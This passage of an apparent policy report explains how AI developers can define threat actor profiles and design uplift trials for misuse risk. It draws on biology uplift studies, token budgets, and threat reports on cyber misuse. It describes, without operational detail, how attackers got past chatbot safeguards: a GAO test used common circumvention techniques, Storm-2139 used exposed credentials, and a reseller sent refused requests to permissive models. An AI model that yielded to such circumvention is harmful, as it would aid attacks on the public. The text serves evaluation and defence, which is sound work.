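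Critics object that the FBI's label is vague. Investigators can observe that someone blackmailed a child, but they have to infer that the person hates society. Many harmless people also say they hate society, and civil liberties advocates worry about giving officials that much discretion. The definition is also slightly odd, because a true nihilist wouldn't have political or religious goals. Someone who hurts people only to gain status in a chat group might not meet it.

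Another objection is that the label groups together people who differ in skill, money and how easy they are to stop. It could cover a neo-Nazi who hopes to start a race war, a thief who sells him stolen passwords, and a 15-year-old whom 764 blackmailed and then pressured into recruiting others.

Even a rough label helps investigators assign these cases, which don't clearly belong to any of the teams that handle terrorism, cybercrime or child abuse. The label is much less useful to an evaluator, because it doesn't show what the person can do without an AI model.

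Even the damage is hard to summarise. Neves counts at least 5,040 people or entities harmed in Com-related cases over five years, and considers this an underestimate. The total shows that the problem is serious, but it combines people who died, people whom members abused, and organisations that suffered damage, so it can't be used in a formula that needs the harm per success.

### How AI methods spread between networks

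Neves argues that cybercriminals are well ahead of extremists in using AI, and that their methods are now spreading to extremists. Some people are involved in both cybercrime and extremism and bring what they know from one to the other. Guides that circulate in the Com cover fraud and hacking alongside extortion and violence. Criminals also sell finished services, which buyers can use without understanding how they work. For example, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used exposed login details to get around the safeguards on Microsoft's AI service, then sold access with instructions for making fake intimate images of celebrities.

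Some sellers now advertise directly to nihilistic extremists. Neves found one tool advertised as able to uncover people's personal details "in seconds", with a price list and a website like an ordinary software company's. An earlier version of the site listed a contact who administered a Com channel involved in sexual extortion.

The article is good evidence that people are trying to sell these tools, but weaker evidence that the tools work or that many extremists use them, because criminals exaggerate in their advertisements and one of the tools was still in development. Neves also treats a cybercrime group's boast that it was "the supply and demand for the Com" as evidence of its influence, but the boast is mostly evidence of the group's confidence.

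If even some of the tools work, though, an individual's own skill is a poor guide to what they can do. Someone who has never written code but has $50 and the right contacts may be able to use a tool built by an experienced hacker. A profile of a network member should therefore list what they can buy or borrow separately from what they know.

Neves's article also shows how much "extremist" can cover. It describes Islamic State supporters asking for advice about AI models without safeguards. The people who shared prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions were sovereign citizens, who reject the authority of governments and courts. They also promoted a chatbot that gives legal advice. Its advice may hurt users in court, but that risk calls for a different test from attack planning.

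### Naming activity before the attacker

"Storm-2139" sounds like a code because Microsoft gives a Storm number to activity that is new or that it doesn't yet understand well. Security companies often have to track an attacker for months before they know who it is. They generally work like this:

1. Analysts investigate a break-in and record the traces, such as the malware, the servers, the way in and the target.
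2. If the traces don't match a known attacker closely enough, the analysts treat them as a new cluster and give it a number. Mandiant's numbers begin with UNC, for "uncategorised".
3. When another break-in leaves similar traces, they add it to the cluster. If two clusters turn out to have enough in common, they merge them.
4. Once they are confident about who is responsible, they give the cluster a lasting name or make it part of a group that already has one.

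After hackers broke into many American government agencies and companies through software from SolarWinds, Mandiant's analysts tracked them as UNC2452. The attack became public in December 2020, but Mandiant didn't merge UNC2452 into APT29, a Russian intelligence group it already knew, until April 2022. Defenders could use what the analysts knew about the methods used in the attack without waiting to learn who the hackers were.

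AI evaluators could usefully record what they have seen separately from whom they suspect. Suppose a developer finds 40 accounts that have made 200 similar requests for help with extortion. The accounts might belong to 40 beginners or to one persistent person. The developer can give the cluster an ID, record 200 requests, and put the number of people at "between 1 and 40". If it later learns that five people ran all the accounts, it can correct the number of people and keep the rest of the record. If it had started with a label such as "nihilistic extremist group", it would have assumed a motive and the existence of a group.

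The method is less reliable for diffuse actors because analysts assume that people who share tools and servers probably work together. If 50 strangers buy the same extortion tool, they will leave similar traces, and analysts may mistake them for a group.

Companies also see different victims and draw different boundaries around groups. Mandiant has called the hackers widely known as Scattered Spider UNC3944, while Microsoft called them first Storm-0875 and then Octo Tempest. The companies don't claim that these names cover exactly the same people, but counting each name as a separate group may count one group several times. Evaluators who borrow a cluster from a security company should therefore record which company defined it and the date of the definition they used.

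Clusters also describe only detected attacks. Like the STIX labels, they don't help with people who have done nothing yet, so the evaluator still has to profile those people from assumptions.

### Ranges, populations and steps

Evaluators can use three devices to write such a profile without inventing a stable group.

The simplest approach is to give a range when a single tier would be too precise. In Zhang's scheme, a member of the Com might be rated S1 to S3 for skill with AI, from someone who types questions into a chatbot to someone who builds tools around models. Group size might be C1 to C2, from one person to about a dozen.

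Ranges quickly become too broad to be useful. If an evaluator gives a range of three tiers for each of the six attributes, the profile covers 3⁶ = 729 combinations, some of which won't exist in reality, and excludes hardly anyone. Testing only the two ends of each range misses people in the middle, who may gain the most. Evaluators should include a range only if there is evidence for both ends, and should state which points within it they will test.

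Evaluators can also describe a population instead of one typical person. In a hypothetical network of 100 members, for example, they could measure how many members of each kind can complete a particular task.

| Members | Number | Success without the model | Success with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 80 | 2% | 10% |
| Regulars | 15 | 20% | 50% |
| Builders | 5 | 80% | 90% |

Across the network, success rises from 8.6 to 20 per cent, an uplift of 11.4 percentage points. The uplift is 8 points for beginners, 30 for regulars and 10 for builders, so testing any one persona alone would have produced a different figure.

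But the numbers of each kind of member are usually guesses, and a different mix would give a different average, as it did with the school leavers and graduates. Data about real people don't necessarily help much, as the summer dip in Prevent referrals shows. It is better to report each kind of member separately and present the average as an illustration.

The average also leaves out the help members give one another. Suppose the task is to build a tool that nobody in the network has. Each of the five builders has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding without the model and a 40 per cent chance with it. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 10 to 92 per cent. Whoever succeeds can then give the tool to the other 95 members, who may never have used the model. A trial of isolated participants would miss most of this effect. If the builders could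 easily have made the tool without the model, sharing would instead make the model's contribution very small.

The remaining method is to describe the steps an actor takes, not who they are. For extortion, these might be choosing a victim, obtaining private information, making a threat and demanding something. This works even if the group dissolves halfway through or the motive changes from money to cruelty. It would also have drawn attention to Rudakubana's file, which already recorded that he had carried a knife, attacked someone and reportedly listed people he wanted to hurt.

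Steps alone don't provide a baseline, because evaluators still have to decide how skilled the people they recruit should be. Many early steps are also innocent by themselves, such as a journalist looking up somebody's address. And a list based on past cases will miss an attacker who finds a new route, which a capable model might suggest.

### Rewriting "online extremists"

Suppose a developer's draft policy promises extra safeguards if a model "significantly helps online extremists". Nobody could test this as it stands, because the phrase covers 764, Islamic State supporters and people who dispute their parking fines on constitutional grounds. The developer first has to choose a harm. If it chooses extortion by members of loose online networks, it can begin with the conduct. The actor is anyone outside a government who takes these steps, whatever their beliefs and whether they act alone or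 with others:

1. chooses a person to target
2. obtains private information or images of that person without permission
3. threatens to publish the material or to hurt the person
4. demands money, more material or obedience

The developer can then describe the population, with a range wherever members vary. The shares are assumptions that it would have to defend.

| Members | Share | Skill with AI | Hacking knowledge | Money | Time |
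|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 80% | Type questions into existing products | None, or enough to follow a guide | Under $1,000 | A day to a week |
| Regulars | 15% | From typing questions to running their own model | From following a guide to planning an attack | Up to $50,000 | A day to a month |
| Builders | 5% | Build tools around models, and may retrain them | Work and solve problems independently | Up to $50,000 | One to six months |

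The definition should also state that beginners and regulars can buy or copy whatever the builders make. The developer then knows that it has to test beginners twice, once with the model alone and once with a tool that a builder made with the model's help.

The new definition is about 20 times as long as the old phrase and covers far fewer people. It leaves out an Islamic State supporter who translates a sermon, because the supporter threatens nobody with exposure. It also leaves out someone like Rudakubana, who wanted to kill and demanded nothing. Each would need its own list of steps and its own population. If the developer has time to test for only one of the three harms, its policy should name the other two as untested.

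## Turning a definition into participants, budgets and tests

A threat actor profile affects a test only if it changes who takes part, what resources they have or what counts as success. Two studies from 2026 show how much these choices matter. In both, researchers tested whether leading AI models from 2025 helped people they called novices do biology tasks. In one, novices with models answered correctly more than three times as often as novices without them. In the other, models made no significant difference to how many people completed a laboratory procedure.

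### Two studies of novices

For the laboratory trial, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) recruited 153 adults around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Staff gave them objectives but no instructions, and participants could repeat each task as often as they liked.

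Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 with the internet but no models (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 40.4 per cent of the model group and 18.8 per cent of the internet group to succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

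Less demanding measures slightly favoured the models. The model group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 per cent of its members kept cells growing, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so a model could slightly reduce the chance of success, have no effect or more than double it.

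Researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere ran the other study, *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, entirely on computers. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered biology questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer coding tasks. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with the internet alone and over 17 per cent with models. The published figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), which is larger than the ratio of the percentages, so it can't be compared directly with the laboratory trial's 1.4.

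| | Laboratory trial | Computer study |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | At most two weeks of relevant laboratory practice; half came from biological fields | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments; some had worked with AI models |
| Work | Physical procedures | Questions and coding |
| Time | 156 hours over eight weeks | At most 1.5 to 13 hours a task |
| Success without models | 6.6% | About 5% |
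| Success with models | 5.2% | Over 17% |

The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the gap. A person can copy down a model's answer without understanding it, but still has to do laboratory work by hand. Participants in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows the movements. They also couldn't catch some of the models' mistakes. In one task, people with models asked for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

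The resources that researchers give participants can also remove the uplift. For one task in the computer study, everyone received the research paper containing the key method. Participants with models scored 53 per cent and those without scored 58 per cent, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers' explanation, that people who already have the right paper don't need a model to find it, is plausible. But the result is weak evidence because they had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

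Novices also differ in what they lack. A biology student who has hardly touched a pipette and a film graduate who is good at prompting are both novices, but they lack different things. The laboratory trial models a beginner who spends two months alone in a laboratory that somebody else has equipped and stocked. Hong and colleagues left out finding premises and buying materials. The computer study models a beginner who needs answers or a design, and it can't show whether that person could carry anything out.

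In the computer study, novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on most sets. The result therefore applies to experts who answer quickly, and a profile of an expert who works on a problem for several hours would need a different comparison.

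*Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (Paskov, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper on AI systems that carry out scientific work in many steps, warns that the meaning of a result depends on design choices that evaluators often leave implicit or barely document. Evaluators should therefore publish participants' expertise, their resources and the limits on what they may do alongside each result. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether two studies disagree about the model or tested different actors.

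### Matching the test to the profile

Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* suggests one design question for each of its six attributes. The table restates each question as a decision and adds an example of how that decision can go wrong.

| In the profile | Decision in the test | How the test ends up with a different actor |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | What participants or evaluators may do to the model | Specialists write the prompts for a supposed beginner |
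| Knowledge of the field | Whom to recruit and what to tell them | Recruiters accept any science degree |
| Organisation | Individuals or teams, one session or many | A lone participant stands in for a group that divides the work |
| Equipment | What the laboratory or practice network contains | The laboratory has a machine the actor could never get |
| Money | Spending on materials, services and computing | Evaluators stop the model after a few dollars |
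| Time | Hours of work, length of the test, practice | An afternoon stands in for three months |

What the actor already knows determines whom to recruit and what to test. Zhang's lone microbiology researcher doesn't need a model to explain the basics, so Zhang would recruit people with doctorates and test whether the model helps them plan. Recruiting second-year undergraduates or asking factual questions would be wrong for this actor. Zhang's five criminals know too little about their targets, so he would test whether a model speeds up research on targets.

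Evaluators should screen for practice as well as education. The laboratory trial's two-week limit on practice is a good example because it is easy to ask about and relevant to the task. A degree requirement would not have distinguished a biology student who had spent a summer in a laboratory from one who had only attended lectures.

Zhang suggests that evaluators who can't recruit people matching the actor profile give participants what the actor would already know. For example, if the actor in the profile can complete the first two stages of a procedure, evaluators could give participants the finished result of those stages and start the test at the third. Participants then can't fail at stages the real actor could complete without help. But a beginner would still lack a specialist's judgement, such as the ability to notice when a result looks wrong.

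Motivation is harder to reproduce. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for those who completed the protocol. Most people who answered the written questions in the computer study were hourly staff with no reward for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist. If the profile describes someone who will spend two years on a plot, evaluators should at least pay for success and record when participants stop trying.

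The profile also determines how much elicitation to allow. For an actor with basic skills, Zhang would test ordinary prompts, including attempts to get past refusals. For an expert, evaluators might also retrain the model, build tools around it and systematically improve the prompts. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can make up for a lack of skill with special access, such as a version of the model without safety training. Evaluators lose that advantage if attackers steal the model or the developer lets anyone download it.

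People who are given a model won't necessarily use it well. All participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in AI, but their use over the eight weeks ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of their work. If a profile assumes competence with AI, evaluators should test that competence before the trial starts. If it assumes ordinary habits, this uneven use is realistic and evaluators should not try to change it.

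Testing teams is expensive because each team counts as one result. A trial that needs 80 individuals in each of two groups would need 160 teams, or 800 people if the actor is a team of five. Evaluators who can't afford that could watch a few teams closely to see where the model helps. They should report this as a case study, since so few teams can't give a reliable figure for uplift.

Evaluators need to justify in writing the equipment they provide, because it helps define the actor they are testing. Participants in the laboratory trial chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they didn't have to pay for what they chose. Evaluators could simulate a budget by adding prices to the list. With $15,000 to spend, a participant would have to choose between a better machine and enough materials for several more attempts.

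Participants spend part of the first hours of any test finding things and learning how they work. Two hours spent this way would take up half of a four-hour test but only about 1 per cent of the 156 hours in the laboratory trial. Zhang warns that short tests can underestimate an actor for this reason, so it is better to give people a practice session before the clock starts. The total hours still have to fit the actor's profile. Hong and colleagues barred participants from studying the tasks at home, which a real attacker would be free to do.

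### What a small token budget assumes

An AI system's token budget limits how long it can work on a task by itself. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at its hacking tasks. For about 8 per cent of these tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

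Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30 per cent of the time with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. A developer that tested only at 2 million tokens might conclude that the model was well below a capability threshold that it had crossed.

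Even with the larger budget, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so a lone attacker with $1,000 could pay for about 100 average attempts. By contrast, AISI has published estimates of the longest hacking tasks that models can do reliably when capped at 2.5 million tokens per attempt. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, an attempt under that cap costs about $3 at most.

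A fixed cap is useful for comparing models over time because they all get the same budget. But using the results to estimate what attackers can do means assuming that attackers give up after spending $3. The cap matters less when tasks are too easy for a model. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in that set despite the cap, so a larger budget could hardly have improved their scores. Evaluators would need harder tasks to measure the effect of a larger budget.

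More tokens don't help with every task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that models stopped improving on a medical benchmark within the standard budget. AISI found that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and hardly helps when feedback is missing or slow. Feedback is probably slow in much laboratory work, because an experiment can take days to fail, so a larger token budget might have made little difference to Hong and colleagues' result.

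For hacking tasks, evaluators should base the token budget on the amount of money in the actor's profile. They can use Irregular's cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 100 attempts at $10 each produce four successes, each success costs $250. An actor with $1,000 could expect about four successes, while one with $100 would probably get none.

Cost per success also helps evaluators decide how long each attempt should run. Successes are expensive if attempts are very short, because few succeed, or very long, because money is wasted on attempts that have already gone wrong. A sensible attacker would choose a length in between, which evaluators can find by calculating the cost per success at several budgets. They should still publish results for larger budgets, because a state might not care about the price.

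AISI's sample was large enough to show that bigger budgets help, but too small to give precise success rates. The best budget also changes with the model. In later tests, AISI found that the newest models kept improving with more than 100 million tokens. A token limit reused every year may therefore represent an attacker with fewer and fewer resources, even if the profile hasn't changed.

### How many attempts count

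Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of completing a task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent in five attempts and 87 per cent in 100. The same model can therefore look fairly safe or very dangerous, depending on how many attempts the evaluators allow.

A model can also average 2 per cent on a set of 50 tasks by solving one every time and never solving the other 49. After 100 attempts at each task, it would still have solved only one. Evaluators should therefore publish the results for each task, because the average alone doesn't show whether the model would solve more tasks with more attempts.

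The right number of attempts depends on the consequences of failure for the actor. Someone testing an attack on a private copy of a program can fail 99 times unnoticed, while someone trying to log in to a real company's network may set off an alarm on the first attempt. In laboratory work, each failure uses up time and materials. Hong and colleagues set no limit on attempts, but the eight weeks available limited how many participants could make.

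The actor also has to recognise success. This is easy when the task is to open a locked file, because the file either opens or it doesn't. But if a model writes 100 laboratory plans and only one is good, a novice may not be able to tell which. Counting the task as solved because an expert grader found the good plan credits the novice with the grader's knowledge. To avoid this, evaluators can make participants choose one plan to submit and grade only that.

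### Working back from a test to its actor

What the testers did sometimes shows who the actor in a published test is more clearly than any description. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that two of them produced plans for a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other two produced plans for an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm.

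GAO judged all four plans workable after research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Each plan took less than 12 hours to produce. The chatbots' safeguards responded in every case, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but GAO got past them with common techniques.

This implies an actor who has ordinary access to popular chatbots, knows or can look up common ways around safeguards, and carries on after a refusal. The planning would need very little money and less than a day, the lowest tiers in Zhang's scheme, although an attack itself would take longer. The actor's knowledge is harder to infer, because experts helped GAO choose its scenarios and check the results. A real attacker without such help might trust a bad plan or abandon a good one.

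The tests are good evidence that the safeguards of spring 2026 could fail against a persistent user. They don't measure uplift, which would require comparing each plan with what the same person could have produced from a web search. To carry out an attack, someone with a workable plan would still have to obtain what it requires, avoid mistakes and escape notice.

The results also can't show which chatbot is safest. GAO tested each one on only one type of attack, so a difference between two chatbots might come from the type of attack. One successful plan doesn't show how often other users would succeed, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

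A follow-up could measure uplift fairly cheaply. GAO could recruit 60 people who fit a written profile, give half a chatbot and the other half a search engine, and give everyone 12 hours for the same planning task. Specialists could then grade the plans without knowing which group produced them. The number of people who gave up after the chatbot's first refusal would be as informative as the grades, because professional investigators whose job was to keep trying ran the original tests.

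### A one-page specification

Suppose a developer is worried about a lone IT professional who knows something about security and wants to steal a small company's files. This person has $10,000 and can spend 20 hours a week on the plan for four weeks. The profile is close to OC2 on RAND's scale. The figures in the specification are invented, except the token limit, which follows AISI's.

| Item | Specification |
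|---|---|
| Decision | Does the model need extra cyber safeguards before general release? |
| Participants | IT professionals with two to five years' experience who pass a one-hour security exercise. Nobody who has worked as a professional hacker or security tester |
| Groups | 82 people with the new model and 82 without, assigned at random |
| Comparison | The internet and the best AI model that anyone can already download |
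| Use of AI | Participants write their own prompts and may use free agent software. No retraining. Safeguards off |
| Practice | Eight hours with the tools, before the clock starts |
| Equipment | One laptop and rented servers |
| Money | $10,000 each, of which up to $5,000 may go on AI. Other purchases come from a priced list |
| Tokens | Up to 50 million per attempt by the AI |
| Time | 80 hours over four weeks |
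| Organisation | Everyone works alone. They may read public forums but not ask for help |
| Attempts | Unlimited on a private copy of the practice network, three on the final network |
| Success | The participant retrieves a marked file from the final network without setting off the alarm |
| Extra test | 100 attempts by the new model with no human help |
| Not covered | Teams, people who retrain models, anyone with more than $10,000 |

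With 82 people in each group, the trial has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 20 to 40 per cent. With 41 in each, the chance falls to about 50 per cent. At $60 an hour, wages for each participant's 80 hours would bring the full trial to about $790,000, plus at most $820,000 for AI. A developer that can't afford this should narrow the question rather than keep the ambitious profile and recruit only 15 people. For example, it could test only the stage where people usually get stuck.

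The comparison group gets a downloadable model because anyone can run one without a company's safeguards. If the group used a commercial chatbot that refused many requests, the new model might seem more capable only because the evaluators had switched off its safeguards. The developer would have to test those safeguards separately, with people who try to get around them.

Before the trial, the developer should test the task on about 20 people who fit the profile, working under the comparison group's conditions. If none of them gets the file, or nearly all do, the practice network is too hard or too easy to show what the model adds. Hong and colleagues ran pilots and consulted experts but still overestimated how many novices would succeed, so a larger pilot is worth paying for when the task is new.

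The extra test shows how much the human matters. If the model retrieves the file unaided in 60 of 100 attempts, a person with much less skill could probably do so too, and the developer should write a profile for that person. This is increasingly likely in biology too. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents can do computer-based tasks that used to require experienced biologists.

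### When the test no longer fits the profile

A test can drift from its profile through a series of small, reasonable decisions. The developer in the example should check for these signs while the trial is running and again before publishing:

- The participants are not the people in the profile. If recruitment is slow and 50 of the 164 turn out to be keen amateur hackers, the average describes somebody more skilled.
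- The comparison group does much better or worse than expected. In the laboratory trial, 6.6 per cent succeeded instead of 18.8. A gap that large may mean that the task is harder than the one in the threat model.
- Staff help people who are stuck. Even one hint for each participant gives the lone attacker a knowledgeable friend.
- Participants leave their resources unused. If half of them spend less than $40 of the $5,000 for AI, the result says little about a determined attacker with $10,000.
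- The model changes. Participants in the laboratory trial got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out, so the result covers a mixture of models. This is realistic for someone who always uses the newest one, but it can't show what any single release adds.
- The pass mark changes. Hong and colleagues lowered one after the trial had ended, but before they knew who had been in which group. Doing so after seeing the results would let them choose the answer.
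- The summary describes a broader actor than the test. "IT professionals working alone for 80 hours" can easily become "low-skilled attackers" in a press release.

Drift doesn't always ruin a test. If participants spent only $40 on AI because they didn't know how to use more, the developer could report the result as evidence about people with ordinary AI habits, which may be a useful profile. To test the attacker it originally had in mind, the developer would need to run another trial and give participants more training in AI. It should list that attacker as untested until then.

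## Checking a definition against observed misuse

A trial can follow its profile exactly and still test the wrong attacker. The lone IT professional with $10,000 was invented, and a trial of such people can't show whether anyone like them misuses AI. Evaluators need evidence about real users to find that out, which comes mainly from developers' investigations of their own services and occasionally from interviews.

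One well-documented case can justify adding a profile because it shows that a kind of actor exists, but it can't show how common that actor is. To change each profile's share of a population or drop a profile, an evaluator needs to know how the cases were selected.

### What 832 banned accounts show

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave 13,873 observed actions.

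They then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding three parts:

- **Threat, up to 35 points.** This covers how clear the user's harmful intent is, how skilled they seem and how they avoid detection. Claude grades their skill from their prompts and tools.
- **Vulnerability, up to 35 points.** This covers how much the model could help with the requested harm, and how far the user's way of reaching it allows automation.
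- **Impact, up to 30 points.** This covers the actual or possible consequences.

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Part of the risk score depends on what the model can do, so a better model could raise it even if the same person made the same request. The increase therefore doesn't show that the attackers became more skilled.

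Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may also have contributed. For every 100 low-risk accounts, their sample contained about 50 riskier ones in the first half and 128 in the second. To explain the whole rise, the detection rate for riskier accounts would have had to increase about two and a half times relative to the rate for low-risk accounts. That would be a big change in one year, but outsiders can't rule it out.

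The requests also changed. Use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's network rose 8.9 per cent, while use for phishing fell 8.6 per cent. This evidence doesn't depend on the score, but it covers only the actors Anthropic caught.

The techniques people requested were better than their skill level at identifying the highest-risk accounts. Most accounts (560 of 832) used Claude to write malware, so that request did little to separate high-risk accounts from the rest. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between systems inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall, and no other technique predicted risk as well.

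Skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, adds that the least skilled users requested about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Counting techniques would therefore be a poor way to place someone in a skill tier.

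These comparisons have weaknesses. Someone already inside a network can do more damage, so lateral movement will tend to score higher on impact almost by definition. Claude's grades may also be inaccurate, which would make skill look less important than it is. Guru and colleagues treat each account as one actor, though people can hold several accounts or share one.

The most unusual feature of the highest-scoring case, a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, was the software the attackers had built around Claude. This software, known as scaffolding, let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human direction. Even the type of request did not reveal this feature. The attackers scored 100 and used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. In June 2026, Anthropic expected scaffolding to remain a useful sign of a dangerous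 actor for longer than the choice of techniques.

### When AI supplies the skill

Three months later, scaffolding already looked like a weaker sign. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that every class of actor it investigated had adopted the methods of the November campaign. Anyone can now download software that does much of the same work. The company concluded that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it.

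The cases include suspected Russian state spies, criminals, and a single French-speaking activist who took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform. Another group, which targeted about 50 organisations, included two undergraduates at a Chinese university. Its automated search for unknown software flaws found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. People who find such flaws would rank as experts or innovators on the STIX scale.

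An evaluator who copied that rating from the attack into a profile would be assuming what the test should measure. Suppose students like these succeed at a task 5 per cent of the time without a model and 60 per cent with it, while professional hackers improve from 60 to 70 per cent. Somebody who sees only the finished attack might recruit professionals, measure an uplift of 10 percentage points and conclude that the model adds little, even though the uplift was 55 points for the students who carried out the attack.

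The skill tiers in a profile must therefore describe what the person can do before AI helps them. The profile should separately list the AI tools available to the comparison group, as part of the baseline. What the person achieves with the new model is a result and belongs in the evaluation report.

The same rule applies to the size of a group. Anthropic describes a weapons-development cell in Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers. Its members assigned separate copies of the model to write code, do research and review the work. If an evaluator counted those copies as staff, the profile would overstate the group's size and hide the help it got from the model.

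An attacker with $1,000 may use far more than $1,000 worth of AI by stealing access. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use an AI service and bill the key's owner. In another case, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks. The profile should state separately how much computing the attacker can steal, or evaluators will set the token budget too low.

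Prior skill is hard to establish after an attack. One of the undergraduates had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so "novice" would be wrong as well. The most useful evidence comes from before the person used AI, such as past jobs, old code or earlier attacks. Mistakes are weaker evidence, because experienced hackers can be careless too. A criminal in the September report ran an elaborate operation but exposed the address of his own server. If the evidence is inconclusive, the evaluator should record a range, such as "trained student to junior professional".

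Anthropic also tries to estimate uplift in these cases by asking how AI changed an operation's speed, scale and depth. It has no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same people would have managed without Claude. The cases are good evidence about whom to recruit for a trial, but measuring uplift still requires running one.

### What a company cannot see

Anthropic chose the cases in the September report because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical of misuse. An evaluator therefore can't use the numbers of students, spies and criminals in the report to estimate each group's share of the people who misuse AI.

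The biology cases are harder still to interpret. Anthropic describes five in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. The Irish Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* goes further than this evidence, because the scientists may have been doing ordinary research.

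In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on avian influenza. Anthropic's classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous requests, kept this work off the company's stronger models, and Anthropic judged Claude's help to be mainly clerical. In two cases about venoms and toxins, the classifiers let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were specialists working on new compounds.

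This is a good reason to add a trained scientist with institutional backing to the profiles, but not to remove the novice. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search of state institutions will find state scientists no matter how many novices there are elsewhere. A novice who gives up after one refusal also leaves little evidence for investigators to find.

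A profile of a state programme should separate what the sponsor wants from what the person typing knows. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a scientist could honestly tell a chatbot that the research was peaceful. If neither the sponsor's intent nor the user's knowledge is clear, as in the five cases, the evaluator should write "unknown" and avoid calling the user an attacker.

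People who hide their aims are also easier to miss. The scoring system for the 832 accounts gives points for clear harmful intent, so a careful user may score lower than a reckless but less dangerous one.

Company records also do not include activity on other services. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, one reseller in the September report sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. As an opinion piece in War on the Rocks points out, free models that run on people's own devices are outside the laboratories' security systems. An attacker who uses one may therefore never appear in any developer's records.

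The records also lag behind the newest models. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in this period. The other cases, which involved weaker models, are useful for learning how people get access and organise their work, but they probably understate what the same people could do with a stronger model.

### What former Boko Haram members described

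Interviews can reach people a company never detected. In the summer of 2025 and early 2026, Juelich spoke with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, who told her they had begun using AI years earlier (*Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026).

Her full study, published in July 2026, draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members from both main factions. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they described using AI to help with weapons, planning, security and reviews of past missions. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* quotes Juelich as saying that AI use went beyond a few curious commanders, because the factions had dedicated units and organised training.

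Several common assumptions about organised groups don't fit this account.

| Assumption | What former members described | Change to a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Jihadist groups adopt AI slowly | Use that began years before the interviews | Don't exclude a group because it seems unlikely to use AI |
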